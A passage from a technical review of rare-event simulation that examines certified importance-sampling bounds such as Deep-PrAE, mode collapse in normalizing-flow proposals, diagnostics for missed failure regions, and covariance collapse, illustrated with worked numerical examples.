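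2. Mark the rectangle between the origin and each safe sample. Under monotonicity, nothing inside it can fail. The union of these rectangles is the hull.
3. Train a neural network c(x) to predict failure, and choose the highest cut-off κ at which every input with c(x) < κ lies in the hull. The learned failure set, c(x) ≥ κ, then contains all true failures.
4. Find the point of the learned set closest to the origin. This is the first dominating point. Exclude everything on its far side and repeat until nothing is left.
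5. Sample from an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on these points, and average the weights, counting a draw outside the learned set as zero.

A simpler method, which Arief and colleagues call the lazy learner, skips the network and treats everything outside the hull as failing. The corners of the hull's jagged boundary then create spurious dominating points. In a two-dimensional test, the lazy learner produced 64 dominating points, while the network produced the correct two.

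The network also lets a solver find the closest point in the whole learned set, not just a local minimum. With the common ReLU activation, the network's output is piecewise linear, so step 4 becomes a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per neuron.

Step 5 needs no simulator calls because the network classifies each draw as a failure or not. More draws in this step only make the estimate of the learned set's probability more precise. Bringing that set closer to the true failure set requires more labelled samples.

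Breitung's event shows the advantage of working from labels. Subset simulation goes wrong when it follows the event's scores, but the failure set is monotone. If no safe sample had x₁ above 2, the hull would leave everything beyond 2 uncertified, and the bound would be at least 0.023. That is about 700 times the true probability, which makes the bound useless, but it would still be an overestimate rather than an underestimate.

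### What the certificate promises

Arief and colleagues prove that the method has an upper-bound relaxed efficiency certificate. This means that, for a chosen tolerance ε and error rate δ, the estimate falls below (1 − ε)P with probability at most δ, and the number of draws needed to guarantee this grows no faster than a polynomial in log(1/P). When P falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², log(1/P) doubles, while the number of draws plain Monte Carlo needs rises a millionfold.

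The proof requires a monotone failure set, inputs with a known, light-tailed distribution, and some regularity conditions on the learned set. The certificate describes how the required number of draws grows as failures become rarer, but not how many draws a particular study needs. It also doesn't limit how far the estimate may exceed P.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, bound the overestimation separately, using the rate at which the learned set includes safe inputs. Their bound contains quantities a user wouldn't know, such as how steep the best available network is. It also contains a distance that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n labelled samples and d input dimensions. With 15 dimensions, halving this distance takes about 33,000 times as many samples.

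Dimension limits how much probability the hull covers. For 15 independent normal inputs in the positive quadrant, the chance that one nominal draw lies inside the rectangle of another is 1 in 32,768. The hull of 10,000 safe nominal draws would therefore cover less than a third of the quadrant's probability on average. Useful bounds need safe samples much farther out, close to the failure boundary, and producing them is itself a rare-event problem.

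### Four experiments

In the two-dimensional test, Arief and colleagues estimated failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴ with 30,000 draws, a third of them for the first stage. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. Estimates from multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, were 30–40% too low. Deep-PrAE started from the single Gaussian's samples and still gave valid upper bounds. Cross-entropy with two Gaussians was also accurate, so a better proposal family would have solved this problem without a certificate.

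Arief and colleagues report that the lazy learner's upper bound in this test was up to a hundred times looser than the network's, which is puzzling. By construction, the network's failure set contains everything outside the hull, so with the same labelled samples its exact probability can't be smaller than the lazy learner's. The difference must come from sampling noise, which was very large for the lazy learner, or from an imperfect containment check, which would undermine the guarantee.

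In the second test, failure occurs when a vector of five normal inputs falls outside a ball around the origin. This event has infinitely many dominating points and a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Cross-entropy mixtures with 25, 50 and 75 Gaussians underestimated the probability, yet their estimated errors were small. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds using 49 to 153 dominating points, and larger networks gave tighter bounds. The cross-entropy mixtures probably failed because of poor fitting rather than a lack of flexibility, because a single Gaussian at the origin with 9.5 times the nominal variance has a chi-square divergence of about 17, so 1,700 draws from it would give a 10% coefficient of variation.

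In the third test, a ten-step random walk, the bounds were valid and at most 2.5 times the true probability. Using more of the budget for labelled samples made them tighter.

In the last and most realistic test, a car controlled by a standard driving model follows a human driver whose throttle changes at random every four seconds for a minute, giving 15 inputs. The network needed 42 dominating points in one setting, compared with 5,644 for the lazy learner. Single-Gaussian cross-entropy and splitting gave lower estimates than a 64-component mixture, which suggests that they missed some crashes. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes, so there was no reference value to check the bounds against.

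### Whether every dominating point matters

Finding all the dominating points can take longer than the rest of the study. Four of the researchers behind Deep-PrAE argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) that finding them all is often unnecessary. They estimated how often random noise makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit, a problem with 784 inputs. After a week of computing, they had found 100 dominating points, and there were possibly many more. A single Gaussian centred on the most likely point gave almost the same estimates as mixtures of up to 41 Gaussians, and the estimates agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever it was feasible.

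They attribute this to the way variance measures error. A proposal that ignores a minor failure region has a huge variance because a draw from that region would carry an enormous weight. But such a draw almost never occurs in a run of ordinary size, so the estimate is too low by only that region's small share of P.

Bai and colleagues therefore define probabilistic efficiency in terms of the estimate's error. A proposal is strongly efficient if, with a number of draws that grows more slowly than any power of 1/P, the relative error shrinks to zero with high probability as failures become rarer. The weak version only requires the relative error to stay below 100%. They prove that a proposal is strongly efficient if it covers the most likely dominating point, or all those tied for most likely, provided that standard light-tail conditions hold and there are finitely many dominating points.

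A ten-step random walk supports the argument. With 10,000 draws, using one dominating point gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of ±0.52 × 10⁻⁸. Using all ten points gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, with an interval twice as wide.

The weak version is harder to accept for safety work. When the walk could fail in either direction, a proposal covering only one of the two equally likely points gave an estimate of about half the true probability, with a narrow interval. Bai and colleagues consider the right order of magnitude sufficient for many rare-event problems, but this estimate is too low, and Deep-PrAE was designed to prevent underestimation.

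Even the strong version may offer little protection at a given probability. If the lower threshold in the opening example moves from −4 to −4.04, the lower tail becomes less likely than the upper one, and under the theorem a proposal can leave it out. An estimate from 1,000 draws would still be about 46% too low. Bai and colleagues give this example and recommend the older criteria wherever it is feasible to find all the dominating points.

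Their argument also helps less with a black-box simulator. A solver can find the most likely failure of a known neural network, but when the system is unknown, a sampler can't confirm that it has found the most likely failure or that the regions it missed are minor.

### When failures are not monotone

The two-disk event violates the monotonicity assumption, because inputs beyond each disk are safe. Suppose 5,000 first-stage draws come from a unit-variance Gaussian centred at (3.09, 3.09). About ten will exceed 4.8 in both coordinates, and all of these are safe. The rectangle from the origin to any one of them contains the entire upper disk. The hull would then certify the disk as safe, even though the simulator has already found failures there.

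A user could catch this error without further simulation, because a failing sample inside a safe sample's rectangle contradicts monotonicity. But if all the draws had missed a small failure region, there would be no contradiction, and the hull would include that region as safe.

The evidence for monotonicity in the driving test is limited. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for 10 of the 105 possible pairs of inputs, all drawn from the first five, while holding the other inputs constant. Every plot looked monotone. For tasks that are not monotone, they suggest learning a transformation that makes the failure set monotone. The guarantee would then depend on whether the learned transformation actually did so.

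Flow methods avoid this assumption. The method in *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) requires only that the proposal's support contain the failure set, whatever its shape. However, the Gaussian in the opening example also meets this condition, and a typical run returns about half the true probability. Helal and Elvira also criticize sampling and surrogate methods that repeatedly need near-failure samples to guide them. A version of this criticism applies to Deep-PrAE, because its bound is valid with any labelled samples but tight only with good ones.

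### Certificates without monotonicity

Recent work obtains an upper bound by restricting the proposal instead of the failure set. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, learn an approximate failure set with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. They enclose the learned set in a polytope and use a defensive mixture,

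q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x),

where s is uniform on the polytope. Because q is never below (1 − α)p, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With N independent draws, a mean weight of P̂ (counting safe draws as zero) and a sample variance V, the bound

P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

holds with probability at least 1 − β. It holds for a finite sample and for a failure set of any shape, even if the learned set misses some failures.

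Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a failure probability of about 0.0137. The learned set missed some failures. With a million draws and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for a standard bound from plain sampling. In a cruise-control test with a failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling.

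A trained flow could replace the uniform distribution s, because the bound requires only a density that can be evaluated and N fresh draws made after training. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses such two-stage methods more generally. It finds that accuracy depends jointly on the number of samples used to learn the proposal and the number used for the estimate. It also considers mixing the learned proposal with a fixed reference density.

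The bound is much less useful for very rare failures. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, its last term alone is about 17/N. For a failure probability P of 10⁻⁶, that term stays above P until N reaches about 17 million simulator calls, however good the flow is.

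## How a missed failure region goes unnoticed

Suppose a flow has learned the upper disk of the two-disk event perfectly and puts no probability in the lower one. Each disk holds half of all failures, so the flow's density is 2q*(x) = 2p(x)/P in the upper disk and zero everywhere else. Every draw fails, and every draw has the same weight:

p(x)/q(x) = p(x) / (2p(x)/P) = P/2.

The estimate is therefore 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, half the true probability P, however many draws are used. Because the weights are all equal, the sample variance is zero and the effective sample size equals the number of draws. A perfect proposal would give the same variance and effective sample size. The only difference is that its weights would equal P instead of P/2, and someone who doesn't know P can't detect that.

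The training loss cannot be used to detect the missed disk either. It settles only 0.69 above its minimum, and that minimum is unknown as long as P is unknown. The forward KL is infinite because the flow has zero density where half the failures lie, but estimating it properly requires failures from both disks.

### A trace of probability in the missing disk

Normalizing flows have positive density everywhere, so a more realistic flow would send a tiny share of its draws to the lower disk, say one in 100 million. The estimator is then unbiased, meaning that its average over all runs is exactly P, but this makes almost no difference in practice. A run of 100,000 draws has only a 0.1% chance of reaching that disk. A draw there has weight 0.5P/10⁻⁸, about 240, and would raise the estimate to 0.0024. So 999 runs in 1,000 give half of P, and the remaining one gives about 500 times P.

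The relative second moment of one draw is

∫ q*(x)²/q(x) dx = 0.25/(1 − 10⁻⁸) + 0.25/10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁷.

For plain Monte Carlo the same quantity is 1/P, about 209,000. The flow is thus some 120 times worse than no importance sampling at all, yet its sample statistics look excellent:

| Quantity, for 100,000 draws | Measured in 999 runs out of 1,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
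| Relative variance per draw | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| Coefficient of variation of the estimate | 0% | 1,580% |
| Effective sample size | 100,000 | 0.004 |

Plotting the estimate against the number of draws would not help either, because the curve would typically stay flat at 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for tens of millions of draws and then jump.

A real flow would also fit the upper disk imperfectly, which makes the diagnostics more believable. With a relative variance of 0.25 within that disk, 100,000 draws would give a coefficient of variation of 0.16% and an effective sample size of 80,000. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) proves more generally that if a sampler's density is within 5% of the correct shape throughout the regions it covers, its effective sample size is at least 82% of the number of draws, however much of the target it leaves out. As Arief and colleagues explain, the results look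 like those for a smaller failure set.

*Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) defines the effective support of a flow as the set of points where q(x) exceeds ε times the target density q*(x), for some small ε. The chance that any of N draws from the flow lands outside this set is at most about εN times the share of the target that lies there. In the lower disk, q is 2 × 10⁻⁸ times q*, and the disk holds half the target, which again gives 0.1% for 100,000 draws.

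### How little an omission adds to the reverse KL

Now let the omitted region hold a share r of the failure probability, and let the flow match the ideal proposal everywhere else. Its density there is q*(x)/(1 − r), so

KL(q‖q*) = −log(1 − r).

Leaving out a tenth of the failures costs 0.11, and leaving out nine tenths costs 2.3. The estimate settles at (1 − r)P.

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) includes an unintended confirmation of the formula. One of its targets was a mixture of 40 equally weighted Gaussians in 50 dimensions. A single Gaussian that fits one of the 40 and ignores the rest should have a reverse KL of log 40, which is 3.689. The single Gaussian trained in the paper had a reverse KL of 3.690.

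The reverse KL penalty for missing a failure region is small compared with the penalty for ordinary fitting errors. In a problem with 100 independent Gaussian inputs, a proposal that gets every variance wrong by about 18% has a reverse KL of roughly 0.7, the same as one that misses half the failures but is otherwise perfect. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) calls this tendency mode-seeking behaviour.

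Omitting one of the two disks can even give a lower loss than covering both. A flow with a Gaussian base that covers both disks has to place some draws on a bridge between them. At the midpoint g is 27.9, so with the usual NOFIS temperature of 10, a draw there incurs a penalty of 279. If just 0.3% of the draws landed near the midpoint, they would add about 0.8 to the loss, more than the 0.69 added by dropping a disk. Omission therefore gives the lower loss when the flow cannot make the bridge thin enough.

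### Mode collapse in trained samplers

Physicists and statisticians use the term "mode collapse" when a learned distribution misses one of the target's peaks, and they have studied it on targets whose peaks they know. Nicoli and colleagues worked on a lattice field theory, in which each sample assigns a field value to every point of a grid. When the coupling between neighbouring points is strong, the distribution splits into two mirror-image peaks, one with a positive average field and one with a negative average field. They wanted the target's normalizing constant, which plays the same role as P.

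On a 16 × 8 grid, a flow trained by reverse KL captured only one of the peaks. The measured coverage was around 0.5 over a range of couplings, matching the two-disk calculation. The error bars on the flow's estimates were often too small to see on the plots. Building the mirror symmetry into the flow solved the problem on this grid, but on a 64 × 8 grid even the symmetric flow failed to cover most of the target. A flow trained by forward KL succeeded on both grids, but it used 50 million samples from a conventional simulation, and a failure study has no such supply of representative failures.

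Xu found that a sampler can miss most of its target and still have a high effective sample size. The target was a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions. A sampler identical to one of the eight missed 87% of the target, but its effective sample size was 98% to nearly 100% of its draws. Flows trained by reverse KL reached two of the eight Gaussians and missed 78% to 87% of the target, with effective sample sizes between 91% and 97%. A flow that spreads its draws over low-density areas would have a lower effective sample size than these, even if it reached every peak.

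Blessing and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared a dozen sampling methods. On the mixture of 40 Gaussians, every method except the single Gaussian covered all the peaks in two dimensions, but only the diffusion-based samplers avoided collapse in 50 dimensions. On a 784-dimensional target built from images of clothing, the single Gaussian had a coverage score of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, and its error in the logarithm of the normalizing constant was 34. The samplers with the best coverage, about 0.6, had errors of roughly 1,500 to 15,000. Someone choosing a method by this error would have preferred the collapsed Gaussian to the samplers with the best coverage.

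Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, show that a broad starting distribution is not enough to prevent collapse. Their target had two Gaussian peaks six units apart, with 80% and 20% of the probability. They fitted a mixture of two Gaussians in 512 dimensions by reverse KL, starting both components wide enough to overlap both peaks. The components quickly shrank to the width of a single peak, and both ended up on the heavier one. Dropping the lighter peak raises the reverse KL by only −log 0.8, or 0.22. In high dimensions, a random starting point is almost equally far from both peaks, so the difference in their weights determines where each component goes. A normalizing flow in 128 dimensions also inevitably collapsed without annealing, however flexible it was.

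Annealing prevented the collapse when the schedule was right. As in FAMIS, it starts at a high temperature that flattens the whole target. Starting too cold leaves too little time for the components to separate. Starting too hot also fails if the training time stays fixed, because the temperature must fall too fast. Fogliani and colleagues therefore recommend a longer schedule when the starting temperature is higher. These results support the temperature schedule in FAMIS but apply less directly to the thresholds in NOFIS.

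### Why forward KL fails too

With a finite sample, the forward KL can be just as misleading. Take the flow that sends one draw in 100 million to the lower disk. Its exact forward KL is

0.5 log(0.5) + 0.5 log(0.5/10⁻⁸) ≈ 8.5,

which should be a strong warning. But a batch that contains only upper-disk failures gives the estimate P̂ = P/2. The estimated ideal density at each draw is then p(x)/P̂ = 2p(x)/P, which is the flow's own density. The log-ratio is zero at every draw, so the estimated forward KL is zero and its gradient averages to zero.

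In *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a flow by forward KL that captured only two of the target's four wells (areas of high probability) but had an effective sample size (ESS) above 97%. They call such a reading a "fake ESS". The flow started from a standard normal in the plane, and the wells were between 3.6 and 5.0 units from the origin. They obtained training points by moving the flow's own draws towards the target with short Monte Carlo steps, which left some of the wells unrepresented. FAB, which minimizes the variance, also missed peaks in their tests.

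Their remedy adds training points from a separate search, which scatters draws with random noise, moves each one downhill into the nearest well and spreads it out with a short random walk. An extra term in the loss compares the flow with the target at these points. With this term, the flow found all four wells. This evidence comes from one training run per method, but it agrees with the argument for exploring before fitting. The downhill step follows the gradient of a smooth target, so applying it to failures would require derivatives of g and scores that fall on the way to the missed region.

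### Checking against independent failures

Bai and colleagues list diagnostics for this kind of underestimation as future work. The most direct diagnostic is to evaluate the flow at failures it did not produce. Blessing and colleagues describe an effective sample size computed with samples from the target rather than from the model. For failures drawn from both disks, this effective sample size would fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the sample size.

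In a related check, Nicoli and colleagues average the weights over the flow's draws, as usual, and also average the inverse ratio, q(x)/p(x), over samples from the target. For the flow that misses the lower disk, the average weight is P/2. The inverse ratio is 2/P at failures in the upper disk and nearly zero in the lower, so its average is 1/P. The product of the two averages, which can be computed without knowing P, is ½, the share of the failure probability that the flow covers. For a flow that covers all the failure regions and produces only failures, the product is 1.

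Representative failures are hard to get. Plain simulation produces one failure per 209,000 calls on average, so five would take about a million calls. Those five would include at least one from the lower disk with probability 31/32. A million calls is far fewer than the 21 million that a direct estimate with a 10% coefficient of variation requires, but still 30 times what NOFIS used to train its flow. A region that holds a tenth of the failures would take about 29 failures, or six million calls, to detect with 95% probability.

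Markov chains can produce failures faster, but a chain that starts from a known failure will probably stay in the same disk. The inverse ratio would then be 2/P at every sample, so the product would be 1 and the flow would pass. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) also reports that problems with undersampled areas were not obvious from direct sampling. Diagnosing them required validation data from a Markov chain method augmented for this purpose.

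### Restarts, splitting methods and searches

Retraining the flow from different random starting points can reveal a missed region if the runs end in different regions. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025) uses theory and experiments to study a similar case, in which a simple approximation captures one of two peaks depending on its starting point. If each run on the two-disk event is equally likely to end in either disk, the chance that five runs all end in the same disk is 1 in 16.

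Comparing the five estimates would still not reveal that a run had missed a disk, because both disks have the same probability and every run would return 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Evaluating each flow's density at the failures found by the other flows would reveal it, without any simulator calls. An equal mixture of the flows would then cover both disks.

Restarts are much weaker evidence when one region attracts nearly every run, as the heavier peak did for Fogliani and colleagues. If a region attracts one run in 100, ten restarts will all miss it 90% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 300 restarts, or 9.6 million simulator calls at NOFIS's training budget for the two-disk event.

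An estimate from subset simulation or another splitting method is a more independent check, but it must be precise enough to reveal a missed region. Missing half the failure probability is an error of 0.30 orders of magnitude. In the NOFIS comparison, subset simulation had an average error of 0.23 on the two-disk event with 42,000 calls, so a single run could not reliably distinguish P from P/2. Averaging ten runs might, but would take 420,000 calls. Subset simulation could also miss the same region as the flow, since both methods usually move toward lower scores.

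Xu tested this kind of comparison using sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that includes subset simulation, as the reference method. The gap between the reference method's estimate of the normalizing constant and the sampler's own estimate gives the missing share. On the hardest of three targets, this result was still off by 0.11 on average after the reference method had used 2.8 times the sampler's training budget. With small budgets, the reference method tends to underestimate the constant too, and the comparison then shows nothing missing. Xu also proves that the comparison cannot detect wrong proportions among regions the sampler reaches. This matters less for a failure probability, because the importance weights correct the proportions if every region receives enough draws.

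Xu's alternative is to search for missing peaks directly:

1. Start an optimizer from many widely scattered points and let each one climb to a peak of the target.
2. Approximate the probability around each peak by that of a Gaussian with the same height and curvature.
3. Assign the sampler's draws to the nearest peak and add up the shortfalls.

A search can find a missing peak with one point near it, but correcting the omission requires retraining. With 256 starting points, the search used 2.7% of the training budget and estimated the missing share to within about 0.02 on one target and 0.0014 on the two harder ones. Xu also compares these peaks with those found from a quarter as many starting points, and distrusts the result if the larger search found noticeably more. Of 60 searches, 16 passed this check and a related one, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01.

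Adding starting points does not always reveal missed peaks. Searches with 8 and 32 starting points found the same four of the eight peaks, so the result looked stable, but the estimated share was wrong by 0.29. The search also broke down on a cluster of 13 atoms with around 1,500 stable arrangements. At the higher temperatures Xu tried, 500 starting points captured only 3% to 4% of the probability that a larger search found.

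To handle failure events, the method would need a smooth target, such as the sigmoid version, because the ideal proposal peaks on the failure boundary, where its density jumps and has no curvature. It would also need first and second derivatives of g. If a failure region had no near-failures around it, the optimizer would have no slope to follow toward it.

### Defensive draws

A defensive mixture with a 10% nominal share, 0.1p(x) + 0.9q(x), caps every importance weight at 10, which limits how much a missed region can inflate the variance. If the flow has almost no density in the lower disk, the relative second moment is about 0.5/(0.1P), or one million. This is below the 25 million without the defensive draws, but still five times the value for plain Monte Carlo.

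The mixture doesn't reliably find the missing disk either. About 10,000 of every 100,000 draws come from the nominal distribution, and the chance that at least one of them lands in the disk is 2.4%. If one does, its weight of 10 adds 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, which is then 21 times too high, though a user would at least notice that one draw dominates the result. In the other 97.6% of runs, the estimate stays near half of P.

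If 10,000 nominal draws all miss a region, then with 95% confidence its nominal probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. This is because the draws all miss a region of probability m with probability of about exp(−10,000m), which is 5% when m is 3 × 10⁻⁴. The limit is about 125 times the true probability of the lower disk and 63 times P. A 95% chance of hitting the disk would require 1.25 million nominal draws, or 12.5 million draws in total.

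A 10% defensive share should add little error when the flow already covers every region, because the mixture's density is never below 0.9q(x) and the second moment can therefore rise by at most 11%. Lorek and colleagues measured a much larger loss on the two-disk event with 100,000 draws. The coefficient of variation was 7.5% for a Gaussian mixture with a 10% nominal share and 1.8% for one without. They kept the nominal share in place throughout training and constrained the covariances only in the mixture without it, so most of the gap must reflect how well each mixture was trained. Training the proposal first and adding the nominal draws afterwards would lose less precision.

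Drawing the defensive share from a broader distribution improves the chance of a hit. Of 10,000 draws from the Cauchy distribution that FAMIS uses, about 14 would land in the lower disk. This advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows, and the broader distribution does not give a tighter general bound. Zero hits in a region limit its probability under the Cauchy distribution. To bound its probability under the nominal distribution, that limit must be multiplied by the region's largest ratio of nominal to Cauchy density, p(x)/c(x). This ratio is 2.3 around (1, 1), so the bound for a region that could lie anywhere is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is looser than the bound from nominal draws. Within the lower disk the ratio is at most 0.012, which would give a bound of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, but only a user who already suspected that location could use it.

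### Bounds from samples alone

Samples from any proposal give a valid lower bound on P. The estimate P̂ is never negative, and its average is P, or less than P if the proposal has zero density on some failures. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average: for any k above 1,

Pr(P̂ ≥ kP) ≤ 1/k.

Setting k to 20 shows that P is greater than P̂/20 with 95% confidence. For an estimate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, the lower bound is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The bound holds for any flow and any failure set, even if the variance is infinite, as long as the samples are drawn after training has finished.

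Splitting the sample into m independent groups makes the bound much tighter. The chance that all m group estimates are at least kP is no more than 1/kᵐ. With 50 groups, this is about 5% when k is 1.06, so P is greater than the smallest group estimate divided by 1.06 with about 95% confidence. The flow that covers only the upper disk would give a lower bound of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is correct and close to the best bound its draws can support.

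No similar argument gives an upper bound, because an estimate can fall far below its average in nearly every run. Suppose another failure region had nominal probability 0.001 and the flow sent one draw in 100 million there. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the draws would be the same as if the region did not exist. An upper bound that depends only on those draws and is valid whether or not the region exists would have to exceed 0.001, more than 200 times the probability of the two disks. Xu proves a broader result for any method that evaluates a target and its derivatives at finitely many points with finite precision. There are always two targets that look the same at all those points, even though the sampler covers almost all of one and almost none of the other.

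Given exact samples from the ideal proposal, one could bound P from above by applying Markov's inequality to q(x)/p(x), whose average over failures is at most 1/P. One failure from the upper disk would show with 95% confidence that P is below 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. But plain simulation needs about 209,000 calls to find that failure, and one failure in that many calls already gives an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ without any flow.

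Drawing from the nominal distribution therefore remains the general way to bound the probability of the failures a flow has missed. Showing with 95% confidence that this probability is below P takes 3/P draws without a new failure, or about 630,000 for the two-disk event. Lowering the bound to P/10 takes 6.3 million draws. A trained flow reduces the number of draws needed to measure the regions it covers, but not the number needed to bound what it missed. Reducing that number requires an assumption about the failure set, such as the monotonicity that Deep-PrAE's certified bounds rely on.

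## When a well-fitted proposal has infinite variance

A proposal can reach every failure region and still give an estimator with infinite variance. This happens when a failure region is unbounded in some direction and the proposal's density falls off too fast in that direction, so the importance weights p(x)/q(x) grow without limit. The two-disk event cannot show this problem because its disks are bounded.

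### One input and one threshold

In a simple example from Lorek and colleagues, the input X is standard normal and the system fails when X is above 4, so the failure probability P is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. A Gaussian fitted by forward KL matches the mean and variance of X among failures, 4.2256 and 0.0467. For reverse KL on the softened target, they report a mean of 3.2782 and a variance of 0.4306. Those two values solve their equations for a softening width of about 0.25, whereas their stated width of 0.1 gives roughly 4.08 and 0.08. With either width, both the forward and reverse KL proposals give an estimate of P with infinite variance.

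The variance is finite only if the second moment of the weights is:

∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx, taken over x above 4.

For a Gaussian proposal with mean μ and variance σ², the numerator contributes exp(−x²) and the denominator contributes exp((x − μ)²/(2σ²)). Collecting terms, the integrand is proportional to

exp( (1/(2σ²) − 1) x² − μx/σ² ).

If σ² is below ½, the coefficient of x² is positive, so the integrand grows without limit and the integral diverges. If σ² is above ½, the integral converges. At exactly ½, only the linear term remains, and the integral converges if μ is positive. With the variance fixed at 1, forward KL picks the same mean of 4.2256, and the relative variance per draw is an acceptable 4.5.

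For the forward-KL Gaussian with variance 0.0467, the weights grow like this:

| Input x | Failures above x | Chance that a draw exceeds x | Weight at x, divided by P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 17% | 21% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| 5.5 | 0.06% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 66,000 |
| 6 | 0.003% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The infinite variance here does far less harm than a missed region, because it comes from draws that almost never occur. In a run of 100,000 draws, the largest is usually near 5.15, and only 0.4% of the failure probability lies beyond that. A typical estimate is therefore about 0.4% too low, plus a random error of about 0.3%. The unit-variance Gaussian has an error of 0.67% for the same number of draws, so the proposal with infinite variance would usually do slightly better.

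The thin tail matters more as the sample grows. With 10 million draws, the typical shortfall is still 0.14%, while the unit-variance Gaussian's error has fallen to 0.07%. Error bars are also unreliable. About one in 5,500 runs of 100,000 draws contains a draw above 5.5, and a single such draw raises the estimate by at least 66%.

For the reverse-KL Gaussian with variance 0.4306, the integrand falls until x reaches 23.6 and then rises. No simulation will ever produce a draw that large, so although the estimator's variance is infinite, in any real run the proposal behaves like one with a relative variance of about 7.6.

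Unlike a missed region, a thin tail can be detectable from the sample. In *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, Hickling and Prangle (2024) check proposals with a shape parameter k̂, which describes how slowly the distribution of the largest weights falls off. They treat values below 0.7 as reasonable. A true value above ½ means infinite variance. For a Gaussian proposal in this example, the true value is 1 − σ², which is 0.95 for the forward-KL fit. The estimate from the largest weights among 100,000 draws would be nearer 0.7, which is still a warning. The check would not flag the reverse-KL fit, and in practice it doesn't need to.

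### Covariance collapse

The proposal's tail gets thinner as failures become rarer. As the threshold rises from 2 to 4 to 6, the variance of the failures falls from 0.114 to 0.047 to 0.024, roughly as one over the square of the threshold, and the forward-KL Gaussian has the same variance. For a one-sided threshold on a single input, the fitted variance is below ½ whenever P is below about 0.71, which includes all rare events.

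Lorek and colleagues state the general version, which they call covariance collapse. If the failures' covariance shrinks towards zero in some direction as the event gets rarer, the covariance of the Gaussian that minimizes forward KL also shrinks towards zero in that direction. Better optimization does not help, because the collapsed Gaussian is the optimum.

A collapsed proposal can still give weights with finite variance. The single Gaussian fitted to the two disks has a variance of only 0.14 across the diagonal, but its chi-square divergence is finite because the disks are bounded, which keeps the weights from growing very large.

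### A floor under the covariance

Lorek and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for the estimator to have finite variance, whatever the failure set. Let the nominal distribution be Gaussian with covariance Σ, and let the proposal be a mixture of Gaussians with covariances Σₖ. The condition is that Σₖ − ½Σ is positive definite for every component.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The mixture density is at least πₖqₖ(x) for any single component k, so the second moment is at most (1/πₖ) ∫ p(x)²/qₖ(x) dx. Extending this integral from the failure set to the whole space can only increase it.
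2. Apart from linear terms, the exponent of p²/qₖ is minus a quadratic form with matrix Σ⁻¹ − ½Σₖ⁻¹.
3. If Σₖ exceeds ½Σ, this matrix is positive definite. The integrand then decays like a Gaussian in every direction, and the integral is finite.

The first step uses only one component, so one sufficiently broad component is enough, even if the others are narrow. Lorek and colleagues impose the condition on every component because that version is easy to check and to enforce during training. They write each covariance as LₖLₖᵀ + ½Σ and train only Lₖ. The threshold of ½ was already known for single Gaussians.

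However, the floor also stops components from concentrating where the failures are. The table compares the paper's full cross-entropy and reverse-KL baselines, which don't use the coverage-first search, with and without the floor. The entries are coefficients of variation from 100,000 draws.

| Event (inputs) | Forward KL, no floor | Forward KL, floor | Reverse KL, no floor | Reverse KL, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
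| Two disks (2) | 0.56% | 0.83% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Powell (40) | 0.86% | 3.3% | 24% | 3.2% |
| ResNet (62) | estimate of zero | 25% | 0.87% | 0.89% |
| Linear (100) | estimate of zero | 58% | 0.27% | 0.61% |

Several of these figures are identical in their tables for 6 and 16 components, so the comparison may combine results from different mixture sizes, but the pattern is still informative. On the Powell event, the floor multiplied the variance of the forward-KL estimate by about 14. On the last two events, it replaced an estimate of zero with a poor estimate. Lorek and colleagues point out that these zeros are a different problem from infinite variance, because the trained proposal produced no usable failures.

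### Finite variance and the number of draws

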